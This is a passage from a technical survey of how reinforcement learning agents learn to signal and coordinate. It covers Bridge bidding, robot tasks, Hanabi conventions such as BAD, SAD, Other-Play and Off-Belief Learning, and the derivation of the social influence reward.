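Tian and colleagues first tested PBL on a small game from the Bayesian Action Decoder paper. Two players each receive a card, which is either 1 or 2. Player 1 chooses one of three actions, and player 2 sees this action, but not player 1's card, before choosing its own action. The payoff depends on both cards and both actions. If both players always take the second action, they earn 8. They can earn 10 for every pair of cards, but only if player 2 can infer player 1's card from player 1's action.

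PBL performed about as well as the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) and much better than a standard policy-gradient method. Tian and colleagues published only learning curves for this game. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) puts BAD's score at about 9.5, so PBL's is probably similar.

However, the game is weak evidence that agents need a special reward. Hu and Foerster found that simple Q-learners trained independently on only the team's reward also reached about 9.5. When player 2 could also see, during training, the action player 1 would have taken without exploring, the average rose to 9.97. This suggests that exploration noise, rather than a lack of incentive, caused most of the remaining shortfall.

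Bridge bidding is a harder test. Two partners, North and South, each see only their own 13 cards and take turns proposing a contract, which commits them to winning a certain number of tricks, usually with a chosen trump suit. Each proposal must be higher than the last, so a bid used as a signal also rules out all lower contracts. In this version, the opponents always pass. A program estimates the score of the final contract, which the researchers divide by the largest possible score.

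All the agents started from a policy trained to recognise good contracts from its own hand, which scored 0.038. Tian and colleagues then compared PBL with three reduced versions, averaging the results over six training runs and 30,000 test deals:

- A player without a belief module learned faster than PBL at first but soon stopped improving. PBL overtook it after about 400 training iterations.
- With a belief module but no communication reward, the players did better than this but improved more slowly than PBL later in training.
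- With only one round of belief training, they also did worse than PBL.

The researchers show PBL's final score only on a graph. When players could remember only the latest bid, they scored 0.065, less than with the full history. The comparisons suggest that both the communication reward and the repeated belief training help, but the belief module was also useful without the reward.

The learned bids were easy to interpret. Bridge players often measure a hand in high card points, with 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. For each opening bid, the table shows the average strength of the hands on which North made it, and South's estimate of that strength after hearing the bid.

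| Opening bid | Points in the suit | South's estimate | Total points | South's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | – | – | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One club | 4.8 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| One diamond | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| One heart | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| One spade | 4.5 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

South's beliefs were therefore accurate on average. The convention is also natural, since a player thinking only of its own hand would tend to name its strongest suit. The players may have learned much of it during the initial training.

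North and South shared the same networks, and computing the reward required access to the partner's belief. To test whether the method needed this access, Tian and colleagues trained separate belief modules in a task called Silent Guide. An agent called the Guide can see which of three landmarks is the Listener's goal, but the Listener can't. Both agents lose reward in proportion to the Listener's distance from the goal. The Guide used its own belief module to estimate what the Listener would infer.

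With the communication reward, the Guide learned to approach the goal, and the Listener learned to follow. Without it, the Listener ignored the Guide and moved to the middle of the three landmarks. Like B's safe option, this position limits the loss for an agent that doesn't know the answer, so it also removes the Guide's incentive to signal.

### IWoL and the problem of unseen actions

All these methods need B to observe A's behaviour. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, object that robots often cannot see one another's actions perfectly or immediately. Explicit messages have weaknesses too. In a simple traffic simulation, limiting message size cut performance by about 10–30%, and replacing the messages with random ones cut it by about 60%.

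Their method, interaction-world latent (IWoL), has no reward for signalling. During training, an attention mechanism selects which agents should communicate, and a transformer combines their data into a message $m_i$ for each agent. In the implicit version, the policy never receives this message. It uses a vector $z_i$ that the agent computes from its own observation, and two further networks try to reconstruct the missing information from $z_i$. The training loss is

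$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \lambda_W \|\hat s_i - s_i\|^2 + \lambda_I \|\hat m_i - m_i\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $s_i$ is information available only in the simulator, and $\hat s_i$ and $\hat m_i$ are the reconstructions. After training, designers discard the messages and both reconstruction networks. In the explicit version, the policy keeps using the messages.

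Lee and colleagues call the first version implicit communication, but it is a form of training-only communication. No agent has to learn anything from another's actions. Like TACO, IWoL trains agents to predict messages from local information, but its policy never depends on real messages, so training doesn't have to phase them out. IWoL also shares TACO's main limitation, so it could not help B in the two-door game.

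On ten simulated driving and robotics tasks, the implicit version of IWoL earned the highest average reward on seven and the explicit version on the other three. In a parking lot with five cars, the implicit version succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 55% for the best competing method. Lee and colleagues attribute the implicit version's advantage over the explicit one to what it learned about the world, rather than to better communication. Two competing methods improved on most tasks when given the network that reconstructs $s_i$, so the extra training signal from this network probably explains part of IWoL's lead.

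They also compared the implicit version with the Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP), in which agents encode messages in visible actions. The table gives success rates for IWoL and the best of three ICP variants.

| Task | ICP | Implicit IWoL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driving in a parking lot | 35.6% | 63.7% |
| Walking two robots through a narrow gate | 70.5% | 96.4% |
| Opening a door with two robot hands | 52.5% | 95.0% |

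This comparison doesn't test the objection about visibility, because Lee and colleagues let every agent observe the others' encoded actions. ICP therefore lost for some other reason. It was originally tested on games with discrete actions, and Lee and colleagues had to adapt it to robots, so it may have lost because the adaptation was poor or because it lacked IWoL's additional training signals.

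Poor visibility would affect the two signalling rewards differently. Suppose A always steps towards the correct door, but B misreads the step 20% of the time. B receives only 0.28 bits and earns 0.6 on average by following A, barely more than the safe option. The information bonus would still credit A with a full bit, because it measures A's actions, not B's observations of them. A belief reward would reflect the loss, provided the belief module received the same imperfect observations as B.

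## Signalling with hints in the card game Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They can learn about their own cards only from the cards they see and from what their teammates do. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for agents that train together and for agents that play with unfamiliar partners.

### What a hint reveals

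The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, one 5 and two of every other rank. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card it adds, so the highest possible score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- play a card without seeing it, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit on a stack;
- discard a card, which earns back one of the team's eight hint tokens;
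- spend a token on a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in a teammate's hand.

The game ends early if the team loses its third life, and under the strict rules its score is then 0.

A hint such as "your second and fourth cards are red" is literally true whatever the player's reason for giving it. The player's choice of that hint over other hints, or over playing or discarding a card, can also carry information. If a team names a colour only when the card is playable, "red" also means "play this card". The rules guarantee the literal content, but the extra meaning is an implicit signal that works only if both players share the convention.

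Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how much a player can learn from the literal content of hints alone. In their example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The cards in view leave eight candidates, of which three fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s). Based on the literal content alone, playing the card has a 5/8 chance of failing. If the partner only points out playable cards, playing it would never fail.

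The *convention gap* is the average literal probability of failure minus the actual failure rate. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, players use only what they have seen and heard, and a partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content. For pairs of people on the website hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 percentage points over 9,017 plays. This shows that the choices carried information beyond their literal content. The players need not have agreed on conventions, though, because a partner who prefers to point out useful cards also produces a gap.

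### How exploration blurs signals

Agents discover conventions by trying random actions, which makes their signals less reliable. In the two-door game, B does better to ignore A once A explores more than half the time, and this threshold is lower when signalling reduces the team's reward. Suppose A marks the right door with a detour that reduces the reward by 0.2, but A's action is random with probability $e$. Following A earns $1 - e$ on average without the detour penalty and $0.8 - e$ with it. A team that explores more than 30% of the time therefore earns less during training than a team that skips the detour and always takes the safe option.

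Hu and Foerster describe the effect for any number of actions. If a player has $|U|$ actions and explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of seeing action $u$ when the true situation is $\tau$ is

$$P(u \mid \tau) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u = u^*(\tau)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|},$$

where $u^*(\tau)$ is the *greedy action*, the one that the player currently rates highest. Without the last term, an observer could rule out every situation in which the player would have preferred another action. With it, nothing can be ruled out completely.

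Random exploration obscures rare signals the most. A player in two-player Hanabi has up to 20 actions: playing any of five cards, discarding any of the five, or giving one of ten hints. Suppose a convention reserves one hint for a situation that arises on 1% of turns, and players choose a random action 10% of the time. The hint then appears deliberately on 0.9% of turns and by accident on 0.5%, so a partner who sees it should be only about 65% sure of its meaning.

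### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues solved this problem by exploring with plans instead of single actions. Their method, the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), uses an imaginary coordinator that knows only what all the players know. On each turn, the coordinator picks a plan that assigns an action to every set of cards the acting player might see. All the players generate the same plan because they share a random seed. The acting player then takes the action assigned to the cards it sees.

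The acting agent's partner knows the plan, so it can rule out every hand for which the plan lists a different action from the one taken. In the two-door game, the plan might be "stay put for door 1, take the detour for door 2" in one episode and the reverse in the next. Although the plan is random, B can always decode A's action. Policy Belief Learning also tracks a belief about hidden information, but unlike BAD, it needs an extra reward for informing the partner.

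In Hanabi, two players can start with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands, too many to compute an exact probability for each. The researchers instead kept separate probabilities for each card and updated them with 3,000 sampled hands per step in training. BAD averaged 24.17 points in the two-player game, compared with 23.92 for a recurrent network without the decoder and 23.37 for FireFlower, the best hand-written program they knew of. These averages include points from games in which the team lost its third life. Under the strict rules, which don't count those points, BAD averaged 23.92.

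In one easily interpreted convention, when an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", its partner played its own newest card next in more than 80% of cases. Players usually know least about their newest card, so a single hint that tells them to play it is very valuable. The researchers estimated that about 40% of the information the agents had about their hands came from conventions. The agents also sometimes tried to play cards that did not fit, giving up a life to send a message.

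### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD needs an explicit belief designed around the rules of the game. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) removes the exploration noise without such a belief. During training, each agent computes its greedy action and may then take a random one instead. Only the action taken affects the game, but teammates receive both actions as inputs, so they can learn what the greedy action means while the agent continues to explore.

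After training, the agents stop exploring, so the action they take is always the greedy one. Teammates can therefore copy the action they see into the extra input. This exactly reconstructs the message that was sent only during training, so SAD doesn't need to remove its messages gradually as TACO does. The method requires agents to see each other's actions. If they saw only the effects, another network would have to infer the actions.

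The table gives average scores over 13 training runs and the score of SAD's best run, all under the strict rules. SAD builds on VDN, while independent Q-learning trains each agent separately.

| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD | SAD, best run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 | 24.01 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 | 23.93 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 | 23.81 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 | 23.01 |

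SAD clearly improves on VDN only with five players. This may be because the other methods had little exploration noise to overcome. Exploration rates ranged from almost zero to 10%, and most simulators explored less than 1% of the time.

Hu and Foerster also trained the agents to predict hidden properties of their cards. This raised the best two-player score to 24.08 but lowered the average with three or more players. With three to five players, hand-written programs that used a code based on a puzzle about hats still did much better than any of these agents.

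### The Implicit Channel Protocol

Designers can also give agents a code and let them learn only what to say with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, developed the Implicit Channel Protocol (ICP), the method that Lee and colleagues compared with IWoL on robots, along these lines. It works as follows:

1. Designers pick out the *scouting actions*. These mainly change what agents observe, and they affect the game in the same way whichever one an agent takes. In Hanabi they are the hints, since every hint costs one token.
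2. Designers give all the agents the same map, which assigns messages to scouting actions.
3. On each turn, an agent either takes an ordinary action or decides to send information. If it sends, a separate message policy picks the message, and the map converts it into a scouting action.
4. The other agents see the action, reverse the map and use the message as an input to their own policies.

Designers can choose the map in two ways. With a *random map*, they pair messages with scouting actions at random before training. The agents then learn to use the messages much as DIAL's agents do.

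With a *delayed map*, the agents first learn to communicate over a direct channel. Designers then close the channel, assign the learned messages to scouting actions and train the agents further. The direct channel is a case of training-only communication, but the agents still send its messages through their scouting actions.

### The hat code

When an agent has several receivers, the map can combine their messages into one. The idea comes from a puzzle in which players see everyone's hat except their own and have to guess its colour. Suppose A wants to send instructions to both B and C, and there are three possible instructions:

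- 0: discard your oldest card;
- 1: play your newest card;
- 2: play your oldest card.

All the players use the same rule to decide which instruction suits a given hand. A sees both hands and finds that B needs instruction 2 and C needs instruction 1. It adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3:

$$(2 + 1) \bmod 3 = 0.$$

A then gives the hint that stands for 0. B sees from C's hand that C's number is 1 and calculates its own as $(0 - 1) \bmod 3 = 2$. C sees from B's hand that B's number is 2 and calculates its own as $(0 - 2) \bmod 3 = 1$.

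One hint has given each receiver a different instruction. Naming the two instructions separately would take $3 \times 3 = 9$ signals, but the sum takes only three. With three receivers, the sum reduces the number of signals from 27 to three. The code works because each receiver can work out everyone else's part of the message. A two-player game has only one receiver, so the sum saves nothing, and Foerster and colleagues cite a score of only 17.8 for such codes in that setting.

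### Results of the Implicit Channel Protocol

Wang and colleagues tested ICP on three games. In Guessing Numbers, three agents each have a digit that only the others can see. A hint reveals whether one of the seven segments of another agent's digit is lit, as on a calculator display. The game ends when each agent has made its one guess. Agents with a random map needed 8.63 steps on average, against about 12.4 for agents trained with VDN. Three of the steps are guesses, so agents with a random map used about 5.6 hints, compared with about 9.4 for the VDN agents.

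A hand-written hat code could do better still. Each agent has 14 possible hints, enough to encode the ten digits. A could send the sum of B's and C's digits modulo 10, and B could then send A's digit. These two hints and the three guesses would take five steps, so the learned protocol was far from the best one.

In Revealing Goals, four agents move around a 5 × 5 grid looking for targets that only their teammates can see. They can also reveal a neighbouring square. The agents with a random map scored 2.17 times as much as the VDN agents.

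In four-player Hanabi, ICP with a delayed map and the hat code scored 24.91, while SAD scored 23.81. ICP got a perfect score in 91% of games, compared with 41% for SAD. Wang and colleagues found useful messages by first training a policy that could see its own cards, then sorting situations into groups and giving each group a message. When they shuffled which hint stood for which message and trained the agents further, some maps worked better than others, so the literal content of the hints still mattered.

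Both Hanabi scores come from the best of several training runs, and SAD's average was 23.27. More importantly, ICP's agents start with a shared map and the arithmetic of the hat code, whereas SAD's agents must invent all their conventions. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) notes that a hand-written hat program already had the best scores in games with three or more players. With added search, it averages 24.96. The result therefore shows that agents can learn what to say with an efficient code, but not that they can discover the code themselves.

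### Meeting unfamiliar partners

A partner without the map could only read ICP's hints literally and would miss most of their meaning. Agents that invent their own conventions have the same problem. In the two-door game, one team might learn that staying put means door 1, and another that it means door 2. If a sender from one team plays with a receiver from the other, the receiver always opens the wrong door.

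*Cross-play* measures this by pairing agents that did not train together. For two teams with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the score is

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and the superscripts show which player's part each agent takes. *Self-play* pairs agents from the same team.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 two-player SAD teams with different starting weights and network designs in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). The teams averaged 23.97 points in self-play, where agents play with their training partners, and 2.52 in cross-play, where they play with agents from other teams. In one case, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

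The proposed solution, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine, but a stranger would pick the same one only 1/9 of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both strangers can identify without prior agreement.

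Other-Play trains each agent to do well with a partner whose labels are scrambled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, it swaps the colours. A colour that one agent sees as red may appear blue to its partner, so BAD's rule that red means "play your newest card" would no longer work.

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised it to 17.65, and combining the two raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed.

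Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a standard SAD agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the SAD agent. These averages include points scored before the third life was lost, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the SAD agent, so the strict scores would be much lower.

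Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent trained with it used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours does not change that convention. If the doors in the two-door game are interchangeable, Other-Play would prevent a code in which staying put means door 1. But swapping the doors does not change the rule "approach the correct door" or the rule "approach the wrong door". Two separately trained teams could therefore still learn different rules.

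*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses a wider class of transformations, which need only preserve the expected return of the best self-play policies. Agents trained with some of these transformations coordinated well in cross-play.

Most cross-play tests use agents trained with the same code, although real partners would come from different developers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using 22 versions of Other-Play written for the cooperative game Yokai. The researchers dropped 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Agents from the other 11 scored 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with partners from their own, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers wrote all the versions, so those from independent developers might differ more.

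### Off-Belief Learning

Agents can avoid arbitrary conventions altogether if they start from literal content. In Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced, an agent chooses its action as if everyone had played by a fixed policy $\pi_0$ so far and would play by the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a local history $h$ is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\big],$$

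where $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)$ is the belief about the full situation $\tau$ that would be correct if everyone had followed $\pi_0$.

At level 1, $\pi_0$ picks actions at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the hint's literal content, so the agent bases its belief about the hidden cards on that content alone. During training, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the hidden cards with a sample that fits this belief, simulates play up to the agent's next turn, and learns from the result. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its $\pi_0$, so it can also infer something from a partner's choice of hint. Each further level builds on the one below in the same way.

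At least in games where players take turns, $\pi_0$ and a setting for randomness determine a single possible $\pi_1$, so agents that train separately should end up with the same policy. The table shows average two-player scores. The last column gives the agents' scores when paired with a network trained to imitate recorded human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of human play |
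|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score is what players can reach without conventions, and the later levels add about three points. SAD's cross-play score is not strictly comparable, because its agents also had different network designs.

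In a smaller game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play used the light, but different teams gave it opposite meanings, so in cross-play they scored +10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. OBL's level 1 agents always removed the barrier and scored 5 with any partner.

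This caution can also prevent useful conventions from forming. In the two-door game, A's detour does not itself reveal the door to B, so B ignores it at level 1, and A has no reason to make its action depend on the door. B therefore has nothing to interpret at level 2 or any higher level. OBL agents would always take the safe option and earn 0.5, although a shared convention would earn 0.8.

### Playing with people

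In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players to make testing AI partners cheaper. They trained networks to imitate the play in more than 100,000 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved the networks with reinforcement learning while keeping them close to human play. The table gives average two-player scores with these stand-ins.

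| Partner | Score |
|---|---:|
| Another human stand-in | 22.76 |
| OBL, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitation of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without it | 5.43 |

OBL scored highest among the agents that lacked the full set of recordings, even though it used no human data. An agent trained to play with a model imitating the full data set scored 22.59, so plentiful recordings can make up most of the difference. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games. The stand-ins come from a community that teaches a published system of conventions, so these scores may not carry over to casual players.

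Fukushima and colleagues also analysed older games between people and three hand-written agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints by reasoning about what the person will take them to mean, and the third, Outer, does not. Based on the literal meaning of the hints alone, the cards that people played had a 38–41% chance of failure with all three agents. But people's actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% with one of the first two agents to 34.4% with Outer. People therefore relied on extra meaning in the hints, and played worse when there was little of it.

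*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares the convention gaps of people and OBL agents in different situations to find out which conventions they share. The agents' overall gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at OBL level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and one rule, that a colour hint means "play this card", accounted for three-quarters of the level 5 gap. When level 5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint, the literal chance of failure was 41.1%, but they failed only 0.8% of the time. People follow the same rule about as successfully.

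People also use a convention called the *finesse*, in which one player hints about a card to get a partner to play a different one. In 193 cases, immediately after a colour hint about one card, people played another that no hint had pointed to. The literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. OBL agents almost never make such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that OBL may be unable to learn them, because agents at each level interpret hints as if they came from the level below. People on hanab.live don't have to discover the finesse themselves, because their community teaches it.

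Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the agents depend on their main convention. When they stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents mostly played the same cards a turn later. Banning them from ever playing a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 1.84 points in total, but the losses from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77, because the agents could usually convey the same meaning in another way. The agents had no chance to retrain, so these figures probably overstate the long-term loss.

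## How the social influence reward is defined and computed

A hint in Hanabi is useful only if it changes what a partner does. The social influence reward directly gives an agent reward for changing what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* for use in sequential social dilemmas. It raised the collective return in two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest.

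### From counterfactual actions to a reward

Let $k$ be the *influencer*, the agent that earns the reward, and $j$ the *influencee*, the agent whose behaviour may shift. In the basic version, $j$ learns what $k$ has done before it chooses its own action. At each step, the training program does the following:

1. It takes $k$'s action $a^k$ and $j$'s resulting action probabilities, $p(a^j \mid a^k, z)$. Here $z$ stands for everything else that affects $j$'s choice.
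2. It replaces $a^k$ with a *counterfactual action* $\tilde a^k$, which $k$ could have taken but did not. It keeps $z$ the same and runs $j$'s network again to get $p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, z)$.
3. It averages $j$'s responses over all of $k$'s possible actions, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each one. The result is $j$'s *marginal policy*:

$$p(a^j \mid z) = \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(\tilde a^k \mid z)\, p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, z).$$

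4. It calculates the KL divergence between $j$'s actual probabilities and the marginal policy, and adds up the results for all influencees:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid a^k, z)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid z)\big).$$

The marginal policy describes how $j$ would act given $k$'s policy but not the action $k$ just took. No agent carries out the counterfactual actions, since the program only changes an input to $j$'s network. If there are too many actions to try them all, the program can sample a few.

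The influencer then learns from the combined reward

$$r^k = \alpha e^k + \beta c^k,$$

where $e^k$ is its reward from the environment, and the designer sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Jaques and colleagues increased $\beta$ gradually during training. Nothing in $c^k$ depends on $j$'s reward, so an action that harms $j$ can earn as much as one that helps it.

### A worked example

Suppose $j$ goes right with probability 0.9 if $k$ moves and 0.1 if $k$ stays put. Otherwise $j$ goes left. If $k$ moves half the time, $j$'s marginal probability of going right is 0.5. When $k$ moves, it earns

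$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368 \text{ nats},$$

and by symmetry it earns the same for staying.

If $k$ moves only a tenth of the time, the marginal probability is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. Moving now earns

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.18} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.82} = 1.238 \text{ nats},$$

while staying earns 0.025. The average is $0.1 \times 1.238 + 0.9 \times 0.025 = 0.146$ nats per step.

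The table extends the example to other frequencies. The way $j$ responds is the same in every row.

| How often $k$ moves | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| never | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.238 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| always | 0 | – | 0 |

### Why the average reward is mutual information

The averages in the last column are the mutual information between the two agents' actions. To prove this for any pair of agents, write the mutual information as a difference between two entropies:

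$$I(A^k; A^j \mid z) = H(A^j \mid z) - H(A^j \mid A^k, z).$$

The marginal policy is an average of $j$'s responses, so the first entropy is also an average over $k$'s choices:

$$H(A^j \mid z) = -\sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid z) \sum_{a^j} p(a^j \mid a^k, z) \ln p(a^j \mid z).$$

The second entropy has the same form, but with $\ln p(a^j \mid a^k, z)$ at the end. Subtracting it from the first leaves

$$\sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid z) \sum_{a^j} p(a^j \mid a^k, z) \ln \frac{p(a^j \mid a^k, z)}{p(a^j \mid z)} = \sum_{a^k} p(a^k \mid z)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid a^k, z)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid z)\big).$$

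The divergence on the right is the reward $k$ receives for influencing $j$ through action $a^k$, and the sum averages this reward over $k$'s possible actions. When $k$ influences several agents, the expected reward is the sum of $k$'s mutual information with each of them.

Agent $k$ could receive this average as its reward at every step. Jaques and colleagues instead base the reward on the specific action $k$ took, because $k$ can then learn more easily which of its actions had an effect. They caution that agents trained this way may not maximise mutual information, since that depends on how learning unfolds.

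In a single situation with a fixed $j$, ordinary policy-gradient learning increases the mutual information. When $k$'s policy changes, the marginal policy changes too, but this has no effect on the gradient of the average reward because the marginal probabilities always add up to 1. The increase is not guaranteed over a whole training run, in which $j$ also learns and $k$'s actions affect later situations.

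### Rare actions and predictable agents

The marginal policy is an average that includes $j$'s response to the action $k$ actually took, with weight $p(a^k \mid z)$. So $p(a^j \mid z)$ is never smaller than $p(a^k \mid z)\,p(a^j \mid a^k, z)$, which limits the reward from each influencee to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le -\ln p(a^k \mid z).$$

Agent $k$ can earn up to 4.6 nats for an action it takes 1% of the time, but at most 0.69 nats for one it takes half the time. It earns nothing for an action it always takes in a given situation, even if $j$ would react to any other action.

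If $k$ is rewarded only for influence, an influential action doesn't stay rare. When $k$ moves 10% of the time, moving earns a much larger reward than staying, so $k$ learns to move more often. As it does, $j$'s marginal policy gets closer to $j$'s policy when $k$ moves, and the reward for moving falls. The rewards for moving and staying are equal at 50%, where the mutual information is greatest. Environmental reward can shift this balance. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, if each move reduced $k$'s environmental reward by 0.53, $k$ would end up moving about 30% of the time.

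The proof requires the program to weight counterfactual actions by $k$'s own probabilities. If it weighted them equally, the marginal probability in the example would always be 0.5. Either action would then earn 0.368 nats however often $k$ took it, so even an agent that always moved would earn this reward. The reward would measure how responsive $j$ is rather than the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

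The reward also depends on whose information determines these probabilities. In the two-door game, suppose A always steps towards the right door and B always follows. B doesn't know which door is right, so given what B knows, A was equally likely to step either way, and the step earns 0.69 nats. But A's own policy takes the right door as input and gives the other step a probability of zero. If the program takes its weights from that policy, A earns nothing for a perfect signal. Jaques and colleagues' formula would reward the signal, because it conditions the probabilities of $k$ (here A) on the observation of $j$ (here B). A program that follows the formula has to average over what $k$ might have seen.

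### What makes the estimate causal

When agents $k$ and $j$ both run because a light flashes, $k$ receives no influence reward, provided that $z$ includes the light. This is because $j$'s network still responds by running when the program changes $k$'s action and keeps the light on.

Correlation can also understate influence. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much a source helps to predict its target from how much changing the source would change the target. They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update by a fixed rule based on their own and their neighbours' states. On average, a cell's state added only 0.08 bits to a prediction of its right-hand neighbour's next state, but its causal effect was 0.52 bits. Much of the row repeated a regular pattern, so a cell's own past was enough to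 predict its future, even though changing its left-hand neighbour would have broken the pattern.

To isolate the effect of $k$'s action, $z$ has to include any common cause of both agents' behaviour, or enough other information to block its effect. Lowe and colleagues give the same warning about their causal influence of communication. This requirement was easy to meet in their main experiments because nothing carried over between rounds. In longer games, an earlier event may still affect both agents through their memories. Jaques and colleagues therefore include $j$'s current observation and the internal state of its recurrent network in $z$.

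The calculation is called counterfactual because it concerns one recorded situation. An experiment that set $k$'s action at random in many situations would measure only its average effect. Counterfactual questions can be hard to answer when some causes are hidden, but here the program has stored all the inputs to $j$'s network and can run it again.

The program changes only one agent's action at a time. Suppose $j$ goes right whenever at least one of two influencers moves. If both move, changing either one's action doesn't affect $j$, because the other's move is enough to make $j$ go right. Neither influencer receives an influence reward, although together they determined what $j$ did.

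### Acting order and access to policies

In the basic version, $k$ influences what $j$ does within the same step, so $k$ has to act first. If $j$ also influenced $k$ in that step, each would have to wait for the other. Jaques and colleagues therefore divide the agents into influencers, which act first and receive the influence reward, and influencees, which act afterwards and normally do not. With five agents, there can be between one and four influencers. In some runs the researchers also rewarded the influencees for being influenced, which sometimes helped.

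Computing the reward also requires $j$'s policy network, observation and memory, because $j$'s behaviour alone shows only how $j$ responded to the action $k$ took. A simulator can supply all of this during centralised training, and the reward is not needed after training ends.

However, $j$'s policy still takes $k$'s action as an input after training, and in these experiments $j$ received it even when $k$ was out of sight. The basic version therefore allows decentralised execution only if deployed agents can observe the actions they were trained to respond to.

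### Influence through messages

The second version uses an explicit channel. At every step each agent sends one symbol, which all the others receive at the next step. The agent's network contains two policies. One chooses ordinary actions and learns only from the environmental reward. The other chooses symbols and learns from the combined reward, in which the influence term is

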